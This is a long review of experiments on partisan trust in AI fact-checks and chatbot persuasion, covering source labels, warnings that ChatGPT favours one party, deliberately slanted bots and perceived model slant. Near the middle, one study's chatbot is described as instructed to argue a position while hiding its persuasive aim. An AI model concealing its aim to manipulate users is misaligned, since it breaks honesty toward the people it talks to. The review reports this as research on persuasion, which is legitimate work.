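Questions about "AI" or "chatbots" can also hide opposite opinions of particular products. If Republicans trusted Grok and distrusted ChatGPT, and Democrats did the reverse, a general question might show no party gap at all. Trust in Grok appears to be polarised. Pew asked about chatbots by name, but only whether people use them, and found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Google's Gemini and 8% Grok. Many people asked about "chatbots" are therefore probably thinking of ChatGPT.

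Comparable figures from other countries mostly measure use. Lee cites the *Digital News Report 2026*, which found that 14% of South Koreans got news from chatbots every week, about twice the previous year's share. The worldwide figure was 10%. These figures don't show whether distrust in South Korea follows party lines.

### What distrust of fact-checkers predicts

The best test of whether stated distrust predicts how a person responds comes from research on human fact-checkers. Martel and Rand measured trust among 1,000 social media users with eight questions, such as how often professional fact-checkers can be trusted "to check the news fairly". The answers predicted whether people would choose to see warning labels in a later task, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024).

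*Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) reports that Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did. Republicans who knew more about how news is made, or who did better on a test of reasoning, trusted fact-checkers even less, but neither trait made a difference among Democrats. Well-informed Republicans may have noticed real faults in fact-checking, or they may have heard more of their party's complaints about it.

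Martel and Rand pooled 21 experiments they had run on American participants in 2021 and 2022. In ten, participants rated how accurate headlines were, and in eleven they said whether they would share them. Each participant saw between 12 and 36 headlines, some true and some false. The researchers randomly assigned people to see either no labels or warning labels on most of the false headlines, and compared the labels' effects among participants with different levels of trust.

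On average, the labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%, so the effect was roughly half as large for belief and two-thirds as large for sharing. These percentages are relative to the ratings in the group without labels. If a false headline would score 40 out of 100 for belief without a label, a label would lower the score to about 29 on average and to about 35 among the most distrustful.

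Even the least trusting quarter of participants believed labelled headlines less, with no sign of a backfire. The result for sharing is less certain. An earlier version of the analysis, in a master's thesis by Martel (2023), found no evidence that trust changed the labels' effect on sharing.

There are two reasons for caution in applying this to AI. The participants came from online survey platforms, which may attract few people who are hostile to both researchers and fact-checkers. And the labels appeared only on false headlines, so participants were always right to accept them. The experiments therefore don't show whether distrust would have protected anyone from a mistaken label, which matters more for a source that makes more mistakes. However, Costello and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations with an LLM, where people with little trust in AI still changed their minds,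 though less than others did.

### Why distrustful people still respond

Someone can think a source is biased and still have good reason to take its verdicts into account. Suppose a reader thinks fact-checkers label 90% of the false claims from the reader's side as false, but also half of the true ones. That reader would presumably tell a pollster that fact-checkers are unfair. Yet if the reader thought a headline from their side was 40% likely to be true, a "false" label should lower that to 27%.

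The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy sets out several further explanations from Martel and Rand. One is that people trust fact-checkers' skill but not their choice of what to check. A fact-checker who examined ten Republican falsehoods for every Democratic one could favour a side while getting every verdict right, and that bias would give a reader no reason to doubt any particular verdict. Pew's 2019 question did not separate distrust of fact-checkers' choices from distrust of their verdicts. The difference is important for chatbots on X, where users choose which posts to ask about. A sceptic may suspect those users of picking on one side, but that isn't a reason to think the chatbot's answer is wrong.

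Labels may also work on people who never accept the source's authority. A warning can prompt someone to reread a headline and notice for themselves that it is implausible. It can also make them worry that sharing it would hurt their reputation.

Finally, some people may exaggerate their distrust. Republicans who have heard their leaders attack fact-checkers may tell a pollster that they distrust fact-checkers mainly to show which side they are on, which researchers call expressive responding. A question about a specific fact-check gives them less opportunity to do this. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants rated the trustworthiness of specific fact-checks on a seven-point scale. Trump supporters gave lower ratings than Biden supporters, averaging about 4.4 compared with 4.8, but both averages were above the midpoint.

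Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations with an opinion poll, and asking people for their reasons may not help much. In AP-NORC's survey, 71% said that an explanation of how information was gathered was very or extremely important to whether they considered it factual, while only 21% said the same about agreeing with it. But Thaler's participants trusted messages more when the content suited their party, even though the messages gave them no other reason to. People may not notice that they do this, or may not want to admit it.

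Polls could measure distrust better by asking what errors people expect an AI to make about each side's claims in a dispute, as well as how accurate they expect it to be overall.

Stated distrust may be better at predicting whether people consult a source at all. Martel and Rand's trust score predicted who would choose to see labels, and 58% of voters in Caucus AI's survey said they were very unlikely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Experiments on fact-checks usually show a verdict to everyone in the treatment group, so they can show that distrustful people respond to an AI's verdict without revealing that many of them would never have asked for it.

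## Experiments that credit the same verdict to an AI, an expert or a crowd

In experiments on source labels, researchers show people a specific verdict and change only the named author, whereas pollsters ask people whether they distrust AI without showing them a particular verdict.

### One text, several authors

In a typical experiment, summarised by the Institute for Public Relations (IPR), Chung and colleagues showed 645 Americans a social media post containing misinformation about Democrats or Republicans, then a message correcting it. The researchers credited the correction to human experts, an AI, a crowd of users, or experts working with an AI. Participants then rated the correction.

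An experiment like this can test whether an AI label raises or lowers average credibility, and whether it narrows the gap between fact-checks that readers welcome and those they don't. These effects are easy to confuse. Suppose readers rate an expert's fact-check 4.2 out of 5 for credibility when it helps their party and 3.4 when it helps the other one, but rate the same text 4.0 and 3.6 when it carries an AI label. The average is 3.8 with both labels, but the AI label halves the gap from 0.8 to 0.4.

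Researchers also have to assign the labels at random. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people debated a human or an AI and afterwards guessed which it had been. Those who guessed AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's position. Some of them may have guessed AI because they had changed their minds, so the result doesn't show that believing the opponent was an AI made people easier to persuade.

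Because the wording is fixed, label experiments can't show whether people would find a fact-check convincing as an AI would actually write it.

### Evidence that an AI label softens partisan reactions

In Chung and colleagues' experiment, partisans found corrections less credible when they cleared the other party of a false charge. This gap was clear when the corrections were credited to human experts or to experts working with an AI, and significantly smaller when they were credited to an AI or a crowd.

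Average credibility was nearly the same for the AI (3.89) and the experts (3.86). If about equal numbers of people saw welcome and unwelcome corrections, the AI label must have lowered the credibility of the welcome ones about as much as it raised that of the unwelcome ones. The label is still useful to anyone who wants both parties to treat a fact-check alike, but it doesn't make fact-checks more credible overall. Crediting the crowd also reduced partisanship, but its average credibility was 3.66, significantly lower than the AI's.

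Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang (2023), in *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, had already found the same pattern for COVID-19 fact-checks labelled as coming from an AI, a consensus of users or human experts. Moon and Kahlor (2025), in *Fact-checking in the age of AI*, found it for politicised science too, and found that the AI label also weakened partisan bias in whether people accepted the fact-check. The three studies share authors and methods, so they are weaker evidence than three independent studies would be.

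Larger experiments found that an AI label did not make fact-checks less persuasive, which is a weaker result than finding that it made them more persuasive. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury ran three experiments with 3,978 participants in all. They presented fact-checks either as human work or as AI-assisted, meaning that an AI had written the text or retrieved one written by humans. Fact-checks improved discernment even when readers knew about the AI, including readers who had no favourable opinion of AI beforehand. In some cases, Republicans also saw less political bias in a fact-check when they knew an AI was involved.

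Two related studies used arguments and news instead of fact-checks. In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) gave people a message arguing against their own view of universal healthcare. Readers who thought ChatGPT wrote it rated the source's bias at 4.21, compared with 5.06 among those who thought an expert wrote it. Readers also saw ChatGPT as more informative than the expert and less intent on persuading them. Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, had a similar advantage over a social media influencer on vaccination, and Google's PaLM 2 model was better received than an advocacy group on gun control. Lu and colleagues describe their evidence on attitude change as preliminary.

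*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?*, by Huh, Kubin and von Sikorski, examines the tendency of people with strong views to see balanced news coverage as slanted against them. In two experiments, 1,197 Americans read a balanced article on gun regulation credited to a human journalist, an AI, or both. The AI byline reduced the perceived slant, but only among people with negative or middling opinions of AI. The researchers had predicted that the effect would be strongest among people with positive opinions of AI.

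Perhaps people who dislike AI mostly think it is careless, or resent what it may do to jobs, but don't think it sides with the other party. It may also be that people who like AI saw little slant no matter who was credited, so their ratings had less room to improve.

All these results concern opinions of a text or its author. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, measured Republicans' engagement with simulated posts endorsing Donald Trump's statements, which is closer to behaviour. AI labels reduced engagement with false posts more than any other kind, and they reliably outperformed labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no dependable effect. Community Notes also outperformed the independent fact-checkers in the main analysis, but not in every robustness check.

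That is the best evidence that the word "AI" helps with an audience that distrusts fact-checkers. But labels of all kinds together cut engagement by less than two percentage points. Hegemann also recruited only Republicans and used only posts that favoured their side, so we can't tell whether AI labels soften partisanship or work a little better on everyone.

The broadest claim for AI comes from *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger asked 1,000 people to rate 21 political headlines each. Some saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline's accuracy. Others saw a rating from Ground News, a service that classifies the political leaning of news coverage. The Ground News ratings influenced conservatives less than liberals and moderates, while ChatGPT's assessments influenced all three groups fairly evenly.

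But the two signals differed in content as well as source. ChatGPT told people whether a headline was accurate, while Ground News told them the headline's political leaning. A reader who accepted both could still have more reason to believe a headline after seeing ChatGPT's verdict. On average, Ground News raised perceived accuracy slightly more than ChatGPT did, despite the paper's title. The experiment is good evidence that people across the political spectrum respond to a chatbot's verdict, but it can't show that they would respond less to the same verdict from an institution.

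### Evidence of no advantage, or of a penalty

University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and United Kingdom. Participants saw posts on subjects such as climate change, immigration and taxes, with an AI fact-check, a human fact-check or no fact-check. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about the same to both and relied more on the reputation of whoever had posted the news. These results don't fit the idea that AI labels work by reassuring people who think fact-checkers are biased against them. If they did, they should help most on the American right.

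Jason Thatcher, one of the researchers, suggested that conservatives trust humans because "they're predictable, they're reliable, they're familiar". *Online Misinformation and Fact-Checking* (Shan, 2024), a dissertation that includes the same experiments, reports that the AI's advantage among progressives extended to engagement with the posts and grew when the poster had a high reputation. Comparisons between political groups are shaky because the 370 participants were spread over two countries, three kinds of fact-check and two levels of reputation. Still, the experiments compared AI and human fact-checkers directly, and the results don't support the idea that AI especially appeals to conservatives.

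The result doesn't strictly contradict the finding by Chung and colleagues, who compared responses to welcome and unwelcome corrections. The gap between those responses could shrink equally in both parties even if neither party preferred AI overall.

*Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could serve as a neutral news source. The researchers showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented Facebook posts. They asked half of the participants which post in each pair was more trustworthy, and the other half which they would rather read. Each post combined a headline with a source (Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictional "AI News") and an author (a human, an AI or nobody named). Any headline could appear with an AI or a human author.

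| Source of the post | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet on the reader's own side | 64% | 58% |
| "AI News" | 41% | 45% |
| Outlet on the other side | 40% | 42% |

Participants rated "AI News", a supposedly neutral source, no higher than the opposing outlet, even if they generally trusted AI. People were 11 percentage points more likely to trust a post when it named a human author instead of an AI, and they also preferred posts with no named author to those by an AI.

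These percentages exaggerate how much people distrust AI, because participants had to pick one post from each pair. Someone who found both posts fairly trustworthy but slightly preferred the human one would choose it every time. Zoizner and colleagues also told participants that "AI News" published items without any human intervention, which might worry people who would accept an AI's help with a specific claim. News also differs from fact-checks, since people may want reporters to find things out but want a fact-checker only to be fair.

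*Label Over Logic?* (2026) helps to distinguish a penalty for AI from a bonus for humans. Participants judged comments, some of which contained logical fallacies, under different source labels. Among the 415 who remembered their label correctly, average trust was 3.69 for comments credited to a human, 2.88 for those credited to an AI and 2.71 for those with no label. The difference between the last two was not significant. These results suggest that the human label raised trust and the AI label had little effect.

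Trust in a comment does not necessarily affect whether it persuades people, though. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. The message had a label naming an "expert AI model", a label naming a human "policy expert", or no label. It moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The labels did not significantly change its persuasive effect, how accurate people thought it was, or whether they would share it, even though about 92% of those who saw a label believed it. Party made no difference either, but older participants responded about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one.

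The label can also make little difference when the text is misleading. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading article about trickle-down economics influenced readers whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. An AI label therefore doesn't reliably make readers more careful.

An official body with a strong reputation, however, can be more credible than an AI. In China, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, tested a correction of the false claim that pregnant women should avoid flu vaccines. The 543 participants believed the correction more when it came from the country's National Health Commission than from the chatbot DeepSeek or an unnamed source. American partisans might not trust a government agency as much.

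### Conversations with a supposed human

People can easily skim a written label, but in a conversation they spend several minutes with their supposed partner, so their belief about who it is has more opportunity to affect their judgment. Several teams have had an LLM conduct every conversation while varying what participants believed about it.

For *Artificial Influence?*, Goel and colleagues recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. Participants had up to five rounds of conversation with ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and thought they were talking to ChatGPT, a human expert, or another survey participant who disagreed with them. The conversations reduced certainty whichever partner participants thought they had, and 29% of participants switched to the accurate belief. Compared with the fellow participant label, the expert label reduced certainty significantly more,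 but the ChatGPT label did not. Contrary to the machine heuristic, people who considered AI especially objective or knowledgeable were not noticeably more responsive to it.

The conversations in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) worked on most of the false beliefs associated with either party, but not on Republican beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. They seem to have worked because of their arguments, and people took those arguments more seriously when they thought an expert had made them. Goel points out that this weakens the case for using AI to get round distrust of human messengers.

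In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage for experts. Their 955 participants discussed either a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject with an LLM described as an AI or as an "expert". Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. The descriptions produced no significant difference, and making the AI sound more human made no difference either.

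Calling the AI an "expert" only weakly disguised it. When asked about the conversation afterwards, 45% of the people in that group clearly described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Boissin and colleagues got the same result after excluding those who suspected an AI, though excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable.

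That problem is more serious in an experiment that reached the opposite conclusion. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans and Britons with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines and analysed 554 of them. Some discussed a pandemic conspiracy theory with an AI identified as such. Others thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To support this story, the researchers used backstories, delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only in office hours.

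Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points with the acknowledged AI and by nearly twice as much with the supposed human. The researchers had predicted the reverse. Participants considered the acknowledged AI less neutral than the supposed human and a greater threat to their freedom to decide for themselves. In a statistical model, perceived neutrality accounted for much of the difference in belief change, but people may have called the AI biased because they disliked losing an argument to it.

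Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. They made up roughly a third of the original human group and presumably included many of its more suspicious members. Equally suspicious people stayed in the AI group because they had been told the truth about their partner. If the 87 had responded as the AI group did, the advantage of the human label would have been about 4 points instead of 5.9. The exclusions therefore probably don't account for the whole gap, but they may well have inflated it.

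### Why the results conflict

**What researchers measured** explains much of the disagreement between experiments. Most of the evidence in favour of AI labels comes from ratings of how biased or credible a fact-check, argument or article seemed. When researchers measured opinions on the issue itself before and after, as Gallegos, Boissin, Ballot and their colleagues did, the AI label had no effect or was less persuasive than a human one. People can evidently find a source fairer without moving any further towards its conclusion. But the choice of measure can't explain everything, because Hegemann found an advantage for AI in engagement, and the experiments in the US and UK found one in belief among progressives. Ballot and colleagues also found that people rated the AI as less neutral, while Lu and colleagues found the opposite.

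**The alternative to the AI** matters at least as much, because a reader's response to an AI label depends on what they think of both AI and whoever it replaces. An AI compares well with "independent fact-checkers", who have a poor reputation among Republicans, and with advocacy groups, which have an obvious agenda. It compares badly with a respected health authority or a news outlet on the reader's own side. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that their result may be partly due to how neutral the human characters seemed. A trainee social worker practising difficult conversations, for example, has little to gain from winning one.

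The results for experts still conflict. ChatGPT seemed less biased than an expert to participants in Lu and colleagues' study. In Gallegos's and Boissin's studies, an AI was about as persuasive as an expert, while in Goel's, only the expert had a clear advantage. "Expert" may suggest a professor to one reader and a partisan commentator to another. Unless researchers ask participants what kind of expert they imagined, it is hard to know what the participants were comparing the AI with.

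**Topic** seems a weaker explanation. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health, and Xu and colleagues' result could be read the same way. Yet an AI label softened partisan reactions to COVID-19 fact-checks in 2023, and Bard did better than an influencer on vaccination. Zoizner and colleagues expected AI to do relatively better on divisive issues such as abortion and immigration than on veterans and infrastructure, but found no such difference. Topic does limit what we can learn about distrust from the null results. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies that did not divide the parties. Their readers therefore had little reason to suspect a human expert of partisanship or to find a machine reassuring.

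**The year** may matter too, though the evidence is mixed. Hegemann mentions a 2020 study in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information, the opposite of the later result. Ballot and colleagues suspect the reverse trend, with bad experiences with chatbots and negative news coverage making people more cautious. Their experiment resembled Boissin's but took place later and on a different topic, so it can't separate the effect of the year from that of the topic. The meaning of "AI" has also changed. In 2020 it probably suggested a program that sorted posts in the background, whereas most people now think of a chatbot they have used. To find out whether opinion has shifted, someone would have to repeat the same experiment at intervals.

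**A product's name** could help or hurt. Named products appear among both the favourable and the unfavourable results, so naming alone does not explain why the results conflict. None of these experiments compared a plain "AI" label with a named one on the same text. Gallegos and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to models that develop partisan content or audiences, as Grok's reputation suggests they can.

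### How much the label is worth

We can put rough limits on how much an AI label changes a text's persuasiveness. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides the most recent estimate. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy, and some of them saw a prominent label and banner identifying it as an AI. The table gives effects in points on a 100-point scale, and a negative number means that the AI label made the text less persuasive than the alternative did.

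| Study | Alternative to the AI label | Effect of the AI label | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | No label | +0.1 | −1.7 to +2.0 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No label | +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.1 |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Human policy expert | −1.0 | −2.9 to +0.8 |
| Ballot and colleagues | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | −5.9 | −9.2 to −2.6 |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, except for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, which is a 90% interval.)

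An AI label shifts opinion by about 2 points at most in either direction compared with no label, on texts that moved opinion by roughly 10 to 13 points. Compared with crediting a human author, it is more likely to hurt than to help. Neither of the studies with an unlabelled group chose participants for their distrust of AI, and both used texts full of arguments. A bare verdict gives readers less to judge by besides its author, so the label might matter more there. If a platform's users already distrust its fact-checkers, crediting a warning to an AI may bring a small gain among Republicans, but there is little reason to expect more.

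The label has so little effect in a chat partly because people already know they are talking to an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98–99% of participants in every group, including the one that saw no label, said they had been talking to an AI, and nearly 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label.

A third group saw the AI label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and told it to hide its aim of persuading them. The conversations moved this group by only 6.3 points, compared with 13.1 for those who saw the AI label alone. This group also considered the chatbot more manipulative and argued back more in their heads. The chatbot was identical for everyone and the AI label alone had little effect, so the drop came from disclosing the instructions. Because the instructions revealed the aim, the method and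 the concealment together, we can't tell which mattered most.

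## Experiments that vary the AI's apparent politics

Readers can't tell from the word "AI" which side a chatbot is on. If they learn it favours their opponents, they have a reason to discount its verdicts. In the worked example, bias against the reader's side made a verdict of "false" almost worthless as evidence. In experiments, people discount a politically suspect chatbot much less than that.

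### Warning people that ChatGPT favours the other party

The political scientists Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison ran the most direct test, in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. In December 2025 and January 2026, they asked Americans to choose between two statements on each of six economic topics. One statement matched the consensus among academic economists, and the other was a common misconception, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. About 93% of respondents held at least one misconception. Each of the 2,144 people in the final sample discussed one of their misconceptions with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

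Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens, chosen at random. The control group saw only a request to wait. A second group read that AI systems can never be perfectly neutral but that companies work to reduce their biases. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. For Republicans, the warning mentioned mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, and for Democrats it mentioned cable news, X and conservative websites.

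The fourth group read a similar warning with added details about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Democrats. Democrats learned that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each version included a photograph of Altman beside a politician from the opposing party. The details and photographs were genuine, so someone could easily make the same product look partisan in either direction without lying.

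Agreement with the misconception, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points in the control group, by 0.93 after the warning about training data, and by 0.86 after the version with Altman. The Altman version therefore reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general message about bias made no detectable difference, and the details about Altman added little to the simpler partisan warning.

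Most of the persuasive effect remained, even though people had just read that the AI leaned towards their opponents. But the true loss may be somewhat larger than 28%. People qualified for the study by agreeing at least moderately with a misconception, so part of the change is probably regression to the mean. If that accounted for 0.3 points in every group, ChatGPT moved people by 0.90 points without a warning and 0.56 with the stronger one, a loss of 38%. The study had no control group of people who held a misconception but talked about something else, so we don't know how much to subtract.

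The warnings reduced persuasion among members of both parties, and the effect of the stronger warning did not differ significantly between them. It also did not depend noticeably on how strongly people identified with their party or how much they trusted AI. The warnings reduced persuasion even when the misconception went against the person's own party line, as when a Republican supported rent control. This fits better with distrust of the source than with people only defending their party's policies.

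DiGiuseppe and Robison also had an LLM compare pairs of transcripts and pick the one in which the person argued more, then the one in which the person was more dismissive. People who had seen the stronger warning wrote and argued more, but were not noticeably more dismissive. The researchers take this as a sign of motivated reasoning. However, someone with good reason to suspect a speaker of bias should also ask harder questions, so the transcripts alone can't distinguish motivated reasoning from reasonable suspicion.

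The stronger warning also made people less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again, by 0.20 standard deviations. An accusation of bias could therefore do some of its damage by discouraging people from starting such conversations.

The general message may have failed because half of it was reassurance. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also tested a general warning, which people saw before talking with an LLM that tried to change their attitudes or beliefs. As the title indicates, this warning helped people resist. So a warning may not need to mention a party, as long as it gives people a clear reason to be on guard.

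### Fact-checks from left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots

He and colleagues built a political slant into the chatbot rather than just claiming it had one. Each version had left-leaning or right-leaning instructions and could search only news sites that the media-rating company AllSides classes as leaning the same way. Participants saw a list of example outlets beforehand, including the Guardian and MSNBC for the left bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right one. Blue and red badges marked the leaning of each cited source. Nobody told participants that the bots were liberal or conservative, but most participants worked it out.

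In the first experiment, everyone used both bots. In the second, 293 people chose one bot and used it for all eight headlines. The table shows how average trust in a headline changed on a five-point scale.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Both bots used | Bot chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
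| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Wrongly labeling a true headline "false" lowered trust in it even more than correctly labeling a false one. True headlines started with more trust and so had further to fall, but people clearly did not detect the mistake. They were better at resisting the opposite mistake, as labeling a false headline "true" raised trust in it only a quarter to a half as much as giving a true headline the same label. The label "unverifiable" usually lowered trust, but by less than "false" did. Its effect on true headlines changed direction between the experiments, and not all of its effects were statistically significant.

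The bot's politics made little difference to how much participants' trust in headlines changed. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the bot had been designed to share the participant's politics. If we picked one rating at random from each group, the one from the like-minded bot's group would show the larger rise only 11 percentage points more often than it would show the smaller, a difference that He and colleagues call negligible. They found no such difference for false headlines.

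The narrow exception was for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant, usually because they favoured the other side. The bot raised trust in these headlines less when participants thought it was politically distant too than when they placed it closer to the middle. Discounting the bot in this way is reasonable, because a biased source can be expected to confirm claims that help its own side.

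Two other predictions follow from the same reasoning, but the evidence for them is weaker. An opposing bot should be especially convincing when it confirms a headline favourable to the reader, because that is a statement against interest. The first experiment's regression slightly supported this, but a direct comparison found no significant difference. An opposing bot should also be less convincing when it calls a headline from the reader's side false, but He and colleagues found no evidence of this.

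Even the one positive result needs some caution. The researchers assigned the bots' politics, but participants said how far each bot's politics seemed from their own only after using it. Disliking a bot's answer may have led some participants to place the bot further from their own views.

Politics mattered much more when people could choose between the bots. In the second experiment, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates picked the left bot, while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right one. Participants saw only each bot's list of outlets before choosing, so they may have been choosing between news organisations more than between AIs. The right bot was slightly less accurate on true headlines, correctly labelling 80–86% of them across the two experiments, compared with 88–91% for the left bot. A company that offers each side its own fact-checker might attract people who would otherwise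 not ask, but some of them would get worse answers.

### Chatbots that declare a party

The bots in the study by He and colleagues revealed their politics only through their sources and language. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) gave chatbots an explicit party. The 1,983 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, first described their position on an issue they cared about. Each then discussed it with a chatbot that spoke as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Because the researchers varied party and position separately, some people met a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them. If shared politics makes a source more persuasive, that chatbot should have changed the most minds.

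The researchers found no evidence that any of the conversations changed people's positions compared with talking to a fellow partisan who agreed. But people warmed to the opposing party after one of its supposed members agreed with them, and cooled slightly towards their own after a supposed ally disagreed. Nearly all these differences had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least a month later. Participants were also less satisfied with the conversations that defied their expectations.

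The chatbots in this study discussed opinions that people had just written down and confirmed, rather than checking facts, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage on factual questions for an AI that shares the reader's politics. But together with He and colleagues' results, it gives little support to the idea that shared politics make an AI's answers much more persuasive.

### Why an accusation can matter more than a slant

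DiGiuseppe and Robison found that apparent bias reduced a chatbot's influence by about a quarter, while He and colleagues found almost no reduction. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. In He and colleagues' first experiment, a 28% reduction would have been about a quarter of a point on their scale. Their participants rated roughly 1,650 true headlines and as many false ones, which is probably enough to detect a difference of that size.

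One explanation is that the first study made an explicit accusation, while the second left people to infer a slant from a list of outlets. Readers warned that ChatGPT may be biased against their party learn what is wrong and who will suffer from it. Most of He and colleagues' participants noticed the slant, but they may have thought that a bot could draw on partisan sources and still judge a headline correctly, as the bots usually did. Both bots also had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, which may have reassured some readers.

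The studies also measured different things. Opinions about immigration or rent control are part of a person's politics, and people may have held them for years. Trust in a recent headline is less settled, since many participants had presumably never thought about the headline before and knew little about it beyond the chatbot's answer.

The conversations also differed. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, ChatGPT disagreed with every participant and tried to persuade them. In the study by He and colleagues, participants asked the questions themselves, and half of the headlines were true. Little and Nunnari's experiments suggest that people reason in a more partisan way when arguing, so an accusation of bias may do the most harm in a debate.

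If these explanations are right, a public attack on a chatbot could damage its credibility more than a moderate slant in its answers would. A long-standing reputation could work like a repeated warning, and one experiment, covered later, tested this by telling readers that a fact-check came from Grok, X's chatbot. None of the studies above followed people who had heard the same accusation for months, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's 28% comes from a message that people read once.

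### How slanted chatbots seem

People can also form an impression of an AI's politics from its answers. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 LLMs and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models. Members of both parties thought nearly all the models leaned towards the Democrats (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats did (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Readers saw OpenAI's models as four times as slanted as Google's, which they considered close to neutral.

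Models from xAI, Grok's maker, came second for leftward slant. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Grok came first in a later round, which covered models available by late summer 2025. According to Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*, the Washington Post found in a 2026 test based on the same research that even models marketed as conservative, including Grok, cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. Grok's public image as the conservative chatbot therefore can't have come mainly from answers like these, so someone who trusts it because it is "not woke" is relying on its brand.

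Perceived slant is a measure of credibility and doesn't show that an answer is wrong. Westwood and colleagues mostly chose questions about values, which have no correct answer. One was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model from Alibaba said it should, because an execution can't be undone. The model did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers saw the answer as left-leaning. They might react differently to an answer that favours one side because the evidence supports that side.

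The researchers then told the models to be neutral. The new answers expressed uncertainty and used words like "complex" and "balance" more often. A Google model's answer on the death penalty, for example, gave strong arguments for both sides. Readers saw less slant and trusted the answers more. The change was largest among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

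Hall also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when readers considered them unslanted. People prefer a slant towards their own party to one against it, but on average they seem to like no slant best. Part of this result may arise because people who like an answer have less reason to call it biased. The results from the neutral instruction are better evidence, because there the researchers changed the answers themselves.

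### Answers that present both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested how balanced an AI's answers can be. They define a neutral answer as one that both sides of an issue approve of as much, and as equally, as possible. Specifically, they consider only answers for which no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, and choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. A refusal to answer might be even-handed but still not count as neutral, because neither side likes it.

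The researchers took questions on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control, from Reddit posts, many of them angry or leading. They collected the usual answers of five chatbots and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write three more for each question. Two of these each took one side, and the third gave each side a short paragraph and included a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. A total of 7,434 Americans then rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. Scores run from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

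| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
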